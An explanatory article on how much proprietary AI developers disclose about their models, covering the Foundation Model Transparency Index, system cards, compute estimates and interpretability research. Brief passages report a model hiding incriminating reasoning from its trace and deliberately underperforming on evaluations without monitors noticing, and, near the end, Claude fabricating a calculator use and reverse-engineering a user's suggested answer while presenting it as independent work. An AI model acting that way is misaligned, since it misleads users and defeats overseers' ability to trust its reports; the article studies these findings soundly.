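# Transparency and accountability of proprietary AI models such as GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok

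## What is hidden in a proprietary AI model, and from whom

A proprietary AI model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so others can use it only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model computes its output. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them or more. The best-known proprietary models are foundation models, which a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, such as answering questions or writing software. Most people use them through a chat window. Businesses usually build on them through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model and receive answers.

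Most of the public debate concerns models made by four American companies. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one underlying model with different safeguards. Google's current model is Gemini 4, and xAI's Grok series has reached version 4.8. All four companies publish some information about their models and withhold a good deal. How much a person can find out depends on who they are and which step they ask about, from training to the model's reply.

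### From training data to reply

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe to take together, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, produces the answer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticked "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges on the form (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Under the heading for the most relevant web domains, it listed types of site, such as "legal and government resources", but no domains. It also disclosed that it may train on ChatGPT users' conversations, subject to their privacy settings, and that it used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other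 models that it did not name. A patient, a hospital that buys access and a university pharmacologist can all read the summary, but none of them can learn from it whether a particular drug handbook was in the data. AIAL, an Irish research group, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5, which also lists Common Crawl as the only large public dataset.

Training turns the data into weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous number of passages, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights towards outputs that earn high scores. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to make its models produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text written before the final answer.

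The public learns how a model was trained mainly from its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about the data, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 named the broad sources: the public internet, partners, users and trainers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a "proprietary mix" of web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Training also produces versions that ordinary customers never use, such as a "helpful-only" Claude without safeguards. Anthropic engages some external evaluators to test the model with and without its harmlessness training, so what outside researchers can see depends partly on whether the company has chosen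 them.

The developer or its partners control the servers that hold the finished weights. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed. A business customer such as the hospital can read on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for software developers that the model accepts about a million tokens of context, can reply with up to 128,000 tokens, and has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. The hospital can use these figures to plan its use of the service, but not to work out the model's size or design. It has what researchers call black-box access, meaning access to a model's inputs and outputs only. Few outsiders have white-box access, which extends to the weights and internal computations.

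The serving layer is everything the provider places between the weights and the user, such as instructions, filters, routing and version changes. The instructions are usually a system prompt, which is text that the provider puts before the user's message and that the user usually does not see. OpenAI says that it can make Astra refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and that it sets stricter limits for users it believes are under 18. Two people could therefore ask a sensitive question in the same words and get different answers from the same weights. The weights used to answer a question may also differ. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. It put the share of sessions affected at less than 5% on average.

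The user sees the reply and often only a shortened reasoning trace, or none. OpenAI monitors the full trace when the model uses tools. It can also study replies across all its users, subject to its privacy terms, so only OpenAI can estimate how often the model gives bad advice about those two medicines. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), which scores developers each year on what they disclose, found that companies reveal least about training data, training compute (the computing power used to train the model), usage and impact.

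For a typical proprietary model, sight of each step divides up roughly as follows.

| Step | User | Business customer | Outside researcher | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad description | Broad description | Broad description | Public summary, plus whatever the law lets it demand | Full records |
| Training stages | General outline | General outline | Outline; sometimes test access to intermediate versions | Outline, plus whatever the law lets it demand | Full records |
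| Weights | No access | No access | Rarely | Only under a legal power or an agreement | Full access, without a full explanation |
| Serving layer | Very little | Its own instructions, few of the provider's | Inferences from testing | Whatever the law lets it demand | Full access |
| Reply | Own conversations | Its own traffic | Own tests | Complaints and incident reports | Replies and traces across users, within its privacy terms |

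### Withheld facts and missing explanations

Even a model's developer doesn't fully understand it. OpenAI knows how many tokens it trained GPT-6 Astra on and has chosen to publish only a range, but neither OpenAI nor anyone else can fully explain why the weights produce one answer and not another. People who call a model a "black box" tend to confuse the developer's secrecy with this lack of understanding, although fixing one does little to fix the other.

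OpenAI knows the token count but withholds it, so regulators can require the company to disclose it. The EU has already obtained a range through its form, and would obtain the exact number with a stricter one. OpenAI would lose some secrecy but would not need to do any research.

Even a model's developer may be unable to explain its behaviour. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a test in which the model had to supply the last word of a passage. It got 76.2% right with no worked example in the prompt, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. The researchers had the weights, the data and the training logs, but could only suggest that perhaps the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. They also left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it has met in training.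 A court that obtained all of these records would still have had only a tentative explanation of the results.

Such cases call for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. While that research is incomplete, testing is the fallback. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning trace. When testers told the model to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI published both findings, wrote that it was still investigating them, and concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their traces.

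Secrecy makes it harder to explain how a proprietary model works. Researchers cannot study a model's internal computations without its weights, so much of this work falls to employees of the company that sells it. When assigning blame, it still matters whether a company is withholding an explanation or nobody has one. A company can claim that neural networks are not understood when it has simply chosen not to publish the information, and a legislator can demand an explanation that does not exist.

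### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that outsiders can get information about a model and its developer's conduct. Accountability means that the developer has a duty to explain its conduct to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences.

The Transparency Index illustrates that a company can be transparent without being accountable. Rishi Bommasani, one of its founders, points out in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that a company earns a point for disclosing that it does not pay its workers a living wage, though the disclosure does not itself raise the wage. He argues that regulators cannot even ask the right questions until such facts are public. That is a fair argument for disclosure as a first step, but it relies on a regulator who will act on the disclosure and can tell whether it is true. In September 2026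 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the original run. Readers learned of the error from OpenAI, and publication of the original scores had not obliged anyone to check them.

Accountability can also exist with very little transparency. American bank examiners read a bank's loan files, give it a confidential rating and can order it to change its practices, while depositors see none of this. A regulator could examine training records and weights on similar terms, but the public would have to trust the regulator. AI companies have so far experimented with a weaker arrangement, in which an outside assessor, called an embedded evaluator, works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. The evaluator can check a great deal but cannot impose consequences, and the company may have a contractual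 right to redact information from the evaluator's report.

### How disclosure narrowed

Three years before GPT-4, OpenAI described its models in detail. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It listed five datasets with the size of each and its share of the training mix, from filtered Common Crawl (410 billion tokens, 60%) down to Wikipedia (3 billion, 3%). It also disclosed that a bug had left some test material in the training data, so sceptical readers could discount the affected scores, and that retraining would have cost too much.

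GPT-3 was never fully open, however. OpenAI did not release the model's weights or two collections of books that made up about 16% of the training mix, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released in March 2023, broke with earlier practice by withholding most technical details of the model. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data. It declined to give the model's size or any further detail of its architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The report showed that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from far smaller models, but its graphs gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the prediction worked but not how much compute was involved. *Fundamentals of Generative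 Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used one of those graphs to estimate that GPT-4 had about 17 trillion parameters, assuming earlier scaling laws still held. The technical report contained nothing that could confirm or refute the figure.

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding information, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models, but did not say which reason applied to which missing fact. Safety is a serious reason to guard methods that a careless or malicious developer could copy, but a much weaker reason to hide where the data came from. Competition could justify withholding almost anything. OpenAI did not mention another motive, that a list of sources can become evidence in a copyright suit. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. OpenAI did commit to independent auditing and planned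 to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing these interests. Such advisers cannot impose consequences, so the plan fell short of accountability.

Disclosure has since moved from how a company made a model to how the company tested it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but the company's account of its training data and process takes up less than a page. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks and on the model's capacity to improve AI. The GPT-3 paper had far less on such dangers. Readers without the underlying records have to take many of the test results on trust.

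### How open-weight models differ

Some developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models, so researchers get white-box access without asking permission. The hospital could run a fixed version on its own machines, write the system prompt itself and know that no provider had rerouted the question about medicines.

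Publishing a model's weights does not reveal what went into training the model. Wan and colleagues found that open developers are more transparent on average than closed ones, but differ sharply from one another. IBM and AI21 Labs disclose a great deal, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are relatively opaque. Published weights also don't explain a model's answers, though they let more people look for an explanation.

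Model weights cannot be recalled once others have them, and this is the strongest safety argument for keeping them secret. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The public product has additional safeguards that the one for vetted organisations does not, but these are part of the service around the weights, so anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

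## What developers publish and what they withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics from Stanford, MIT and Princeton created in 2023, is the most detailed record of what AI companies disclose. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the inputs to a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model and its release, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use, including the number of users and the company's whistleblower policy.

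### How the Index scores a company

The Index scores one flagship model per company. The 2025 edition covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3, all since replaced by newer models.

The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to fill in a report covering every indicator. Seven did, including OpenAI and Google, and they could use the report to reveal facts they had never published. The team compiled reports on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from websites, model cards and papers. It also built an AI agent on Claude 4 to search the same material. On average, for each company, the agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so people still had to check its work.

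Two team members then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company had a week to send a first response to its draft scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. These responses raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

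The first indicator covers how a developer acquires its training data. The team lists six methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, reusing data from the company's own products, licensing data, having people create or label it, and generating it with models. A developer must make clear which of these it uses, along with any others. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the Index, OpenAI's evidence is a sentence from the o3 system card. It mentions public information from the internet, information OpenAI accesses by working with third parties, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers gave OpenAI 0 because they could not tell exactly which methods this covered.

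Anthropic scored 1 for a passage that was only somewhat more specific. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that the company listed public web pages, non-public data from third parties, labelling services and paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data it had generated internally. The company also said it runs a web crawler. The scorers took "generated internally" to mean synthetic data, which is plausible, but the phrase could be read differently. IBM scored 1 for one sentence naming four methods, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

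A difference of two or three points between companies therefore means little. A point also shows only that a company made a clear statement, not that the statement is true. On some indicators, a company can earn the point by disclosing what it does not know and why, for instance if it rents its computers and cannot measure their energy use.

### Results

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. That year IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72, and AI21 Labs third with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The table shows the share of points that IBM and the four companies best known for proprietary models earned on selected topics.

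| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 100% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Computing power and its environmental cost | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Basic facts about the model | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
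| Amount and type of use | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Effects on users and the economy | 29% | 29% | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| Rules for users | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The 13 companies were least transparent about the size and make-up of the data, scoring 15% on average. The next lowest averages were 25% for use, 26% for computing power and 29% for effects. Companies scored far better on rules for users, which they have their own reasons to publish. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use can help a company defend itself in court.

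Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

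The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency, because the team changed the indicators. Only nine stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were adapted from old ones and often stricter. Four companies were new to the Index, and all of them scored below the average. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The earlier rise from 37 to 58 was also partly due to a change in method, since 2024 was the first year companies wrote their own reports and could add new facts.

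Some of the decline is real, however. Seven of the nine companies that the team scored in both years lost points. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs reported using 1.2 trillion tokens of training data. Neither company disclosed this information for its 2025 model. OpenAI's total fell from 49 to 35. Anthropic's fell by only five points, although the team had to compile Anthropic's report from public sources, which tends to produce lower scores.

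### What a system card contains

System cards are now the main documents about current models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards for comparison, covers 28 models from nine developers. It includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from September 2026 and Grok 4.6 from August, so all four companies now publish system cards for at least some models.

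The GPT-6 Astra card is about 28,000 words long by the website's count and, like Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is mostly about testing. Both cards include results from tests of hacking ability but omit the models' size, the computing power used to build them and the books they were trained on.

Published test results also have gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting of AI tests, lists questions that developers should answer, including whether they tested earlier versions of the model and left those results out, and whether the published results come from the version customers get. A developer that runs forty tests and reports only the best twenty can give a misleading impression even if every number is correct. The version matters too, because a result for Mythos 5.1 may not hold for Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards.

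The proposal also raises the possibility of cryptographic commitments. Before testing, a developer would publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of its test plan. The hash would not reveal the test questions in advance. Readers could detect a dropped test only if the developer later published the plan. Anyone could then recompute the hash to confirm that the text had not been altered.

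Model cards also contain little about the people behind the data. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the cards of 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Developers disclosed most about matters such as data sources and licensing, and largely neglected six aspects, most of them related to social issues or labour. Scores varied mainly between model families, with no clear difference between models built specially for code and general-purpose ones. This suggests that a card's contents depend more on the developer's habits than on the model's purpose.

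### Late cards and unreleased models

A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to adopt the model. In 2025, two of the four companies made a leading model available before publishing its card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a first model card in April. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), delays to the card and a fuller technical report led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time.

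No such date exists for a model that a company uses only internally. Google told the Index team that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outsiders, and then open it to a small share of users before a full release. During internal testing, staff can use the model for research or programming while the public has no model card and may not know that the model exists. The Index cannot fill this gap because it scores only released models, and a company's most capable model may not be among them.

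### Estimating training compute from outside

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a rough guide to the model's cost and scale. Among the companies in the Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed it. Outsiders estimate it for the others in two main ways.

One method estimates training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights, so the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

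The other method multiplies the time the chips ran by their speed. Meta disclosed that it trained its Llama 4 models for a total of 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed the chips would have performed about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. But chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they ran at 30% to 50% of full speed, the total was between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10²⁵.

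Both calculations work fairly well because the developers supplied the inputs. For most proprietary models, outsiders such as the research group Epoch AI have to infer the inputs from indirect evidence, such as news reports about data centres or the test scores of comparable models, and the errors multiply. Suppose an analyst takes OpenAI's "more than 10 trillion" tokens for GPT-6 Astra to mean between 10 and 50 trillion, and guesses that the model uses between 200 billion and 2 trillion parameters per token. The result is anywhere from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifty-fold range, and reinforcement learning may add substantially more. A second source, such as a reliable chip count, can narrow the range considerably.

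Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that Epoch AI believes used the most compute. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the largest models. Developers are asked to report compute to only one significant figure for the Index, which would still be far more precise than the range above.

### Reasons for secrecy

For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects its competitive advantages and intellectual property. It gave this answer for the size of its training data, the mix of languages and even the purpose of its data filtering. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that a compute figure, combined with facts about the data and architecture, could help rivals work out its approach and help attackers reverse-engineer its models.

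Google has a point that rivals could combine published facts to work out withheld ones. Stanford CRFM's example answer on energy use divides a model's training compute by the number of operations its chips perform per megawatt-hour. A rival could reverse this calculation to get the compute from the energy figure. But competition doesn't explain some of the other gaps well. OpenAI withheld the name of its cloud provider, for example, though it had disclosed the name a year earlier and it is hard to see what a rival would gain from it.

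IBM earned all 34 points on inputs, and Writer disclosed its compute, energy use and costs. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much priority a company gives it. IBM shows that disclosure is possible, but it had less to lose than OpenAI or Google. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a rival has little to gain from copying a model that cheap. Openness also helps IBM win customers, because it sells to businesses that want assurances about data. IBM warns them in its advertising that some other models were trained on pirated material. One company that declined to take part in the Index said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a firm serving businesses, but the three highest scorers all serve businesses.

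Developers of open-weight models are a better test of the competition argument, since they have already given their rivals the finished model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. These developers may want to keep rivals from learning how they will train their next model, but they may also fear lawsuits. Publishing this information is technically possible, since a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

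Google argues that disclosing information about its training data could help attackers poison it by planting text in sources the company is likely to use. This is a good reason not to publish a list of sites that Google plans to crawl next month, but a weak reason to withhold the number of tokens or the share of text in Spanish. Security concerns did not stop Anthropic or Google from describing how they protect their weights against theft, and Wan and colleagues believe companies can do so at the level of detail the Index requires with little or no loss of security.

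Neither company cited copyright suits as a reason for withholding information, but Wan and colleagues think the suits discourage companies from disclosing training data. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. Private contracts and bargaining with other publishers are more likely than fear of suits to explain why other companies did not, since a licence is normally a defence. Copyright therefore probably explains much of the secrecy about books and web pages, while competition probably explains most of the secrecy about compute and model design.

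### Who can use the information

More disclosure would not necessarily help anyone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three "disclosure fallacies" in rules about training data. Bommasani and Klyman, who co-wrote the paper, also work on the Index and have spent years asking companies to publish more.

The first fallacy is requiring information that doesn't serve the rule's goal. A rule meant to protect privacy may require only a statement that the training data includes personal information. A woman who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her blog can't find out from that statement. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a service that checks whether a given document is in the training data. An investigator looking for broader problems might need samples or the full dataset. Most current rules require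 only descriptions, which cost companies less and reveal less to rivals.

The second fallacy is assuming that companies will comply accurately without effective enforcement. Outsiders can hardly check a description of training data by prompting the model, because a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. They also cannot use prompts to establish whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid its data workers. Even with a sample of the data, outsiders can more easily show that the company used the sample than that it left nothing out.

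The third fallacy is assuming that published information changes behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people neither understand mandatory disclosures nor find them useful, and a warning that publishing them can create an illusion of reform.

The objection applies strongly to documents written for the general public but less to those that specialists can interpret. Few patients will read a summary of training data, but a journalist, a rival or a hospital's lawyer might. IBM also gives auditors and other outside parties access to its training data, so they can check what the company has written. Shen and colleagues still support disclosure and suggest either requiring access that matches the goal or developing technical methods that verify a claim without exposing the data.

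The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies, focuses on how models affect society. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, it reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess what 13 organisations publish about their models after release. It found more public information than ever about how people use AI and how AI might affect jobs, but the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest had made limited progress.

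The same report warns that companies increasingly share information privately, encouraged by voluntary commitments and new laws. Private disclosure can reach an official with the power to act, which answers part of the objection from Shen and colleagues, but the public then has to trust that official. The Partnership on AI argues that companies hosting their own models could publish much more about how people use them, because they can study this without compromising privacy.

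The Partnership on AI's draft Disclosure Recommendations, which were open for comment in September 2026, cover what companies should put in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) explain the thinking behind them in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for the Partnership, which is also a client of Allison-Hope. They argue that a company should first decide who will read a report and what decision it should inform. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society and the economy, and civil society groups about harm to people. A benchmark score that helps a researcher may be useless to all of them. Allison-Hope and Wallace also say companies should report regularly and in a standard format, so that readers can compare reports across companies and years.

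This approach addresses the mismatch between goals and information and would make it harder for a company to drop an awkward figure unnoticed. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want the figures to be accurate, but readers can confirm that only if someone outside the company has access to its records.

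## Why developers cannot fully explain their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read every weight in their models and repeat every calculation behind an answer, but they still can't tell from this why the model gave it. A conventional program contains rules that somebody wrote, such as a line that shows a warning when two medicines appear together in a table. Nobody writes such a line for a language model. Training adjusts the weights until they work but leaves no record of why they do. In Quanta Magazine (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared this to gardening, where a person can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how the plant works.

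Reading GPT-3's 175 billion weights at one a second would take about 5,500 years and would not help, because a single weight means very little alone. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that in some parts of a network, an engineer could scramble the numbers at one step, reverse the scrambling at the next, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for larger units that have a meaning. They began with the neuron, which combines many input numbers into one output.

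### Superposition

A model would be easier to explain if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons in image models do, but that this seems rare in large language models, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. They considered three more exact definitions but did not commit to any.

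While a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. The theory treats each feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to work with, so that every activation is a point on a flat sheet, and suppose the model has to keep track of three features: Texas, medicine and poetry. Two features could each have an axis, at right angles. Three can fit only if they share the space, for example with 120 degrees between them:

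- Texas: (1, 0)
- medicine: (−0.5, 0.866)
- poetry: (−0.5, −0.866)

The next layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. A passage only about Texas gives the activation (1, 0). The reading for Texas is correctly 1, but the reading for medicine is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5, and the reading for poetry is also −0.5, although the passage is about neither. These false readings are called interference, and each equals the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and the Texas direction (cos 120° = −0.5).

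Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The three readings become 1, 0 and 0, so the interference disappears, but it returns when two features occur together. A passage about medicine in Texas gives the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.866). The readings for Texas and medicine are then 0.5 each, half their true strength, and the reading for poetry is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If all three features are present, the directions cancel out and all three readings are 0.

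Superposition therefore helps when features are rare. If each of the three occurs independently in 1% of passages, only about 1% of the passages that contain any of them contain more than one. The network can store an extra feature while making errors only on those few passages. Without ReLU, storing the extra feature increases the total error. In the formula that Elhage and colleagues use for that case, leaving out one feature adds 1 to the error if all are equally important. Keeping all three at full strength adds the square of the interference, 0.25, for each of six ordered pairs, or 1.5 in total.

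Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but kept all five, arranged in a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. A large model has far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The researchers warned, however, that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

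### Sparse autoencoders

If a model does mix its features in this way, researchers have to unmix them before they can read them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation x at one layer, which might be a list of several thousand numbers. The autoencoder encodes x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature it has learned:

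f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Most entries of f are zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the few that are not:

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity as small as possible:

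‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the active features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. Some versions instead limit the number of active features by keeping only the k largest entries of f. Without a penalty or limit, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, which would be as hard to interpret as x itself. Researchers then collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example "Texas", based on what the passages have in common.

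The leftover error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the learned features do not account for. Some of it comes from the penalty. In the example above, if λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder has learned exactly the right three directions, the total loss is lowest when Texas has a value of 0.95 rather than 1, because raising it to 1 would add more to the penalty than it would reduce the error. But the leftover can also contain a feature that the autoencoder never learned. The size of the error does not show whether this has happened, and even a small error could include the feature that an auditor most needs to see.

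### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of active features still doesn't show how the model uses them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked the model to complete a statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

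The researchers first built a replacement model using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features across all layers, that predicts what the original model's neurons will output. Where its predictions differed from the original on this prompt, they made up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They copied attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, from the original without explaining it. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the final word. The result is an attribution graph, whose points are features and whose lines are their effects on one another. The team removed the weak lines and grouped similar features by hand.

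In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was apparently both reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence in the case study, because an incorrect account of the intermediate step would probably not have predicted the new answer. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues later found very similar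 steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph broadly, and longer to test that understanding. Each graph covers the choice of one token, while an answer about two medicines may contain hundreds. Automation should reduce the labour. *ADAG* uses software to do the grouping and labelling that researchers did by hand, although it too began with state capitals, where researchers already knew roughly what to expect.

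Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets outsiders generate attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. They cannot use the method on Claude because it requires the model's weights, which Anthropic has not released.

### Asking the model

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, though asking for one takes much less work than studying the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one group of features estimated that the total was near 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data and learned to add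 by a separate process, so the two need not match.

A reasoning trace should be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to reach the answer, but it is only sometimes accurate. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, a graph of its internal computation showed it calculating the square root of 64, as its text indicated. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another version, the user suggested an answer to a problem involving the same cosine. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate result that would lead to it, then presented this as a calculation, which would have looked like an independent check to someone reading only the text.

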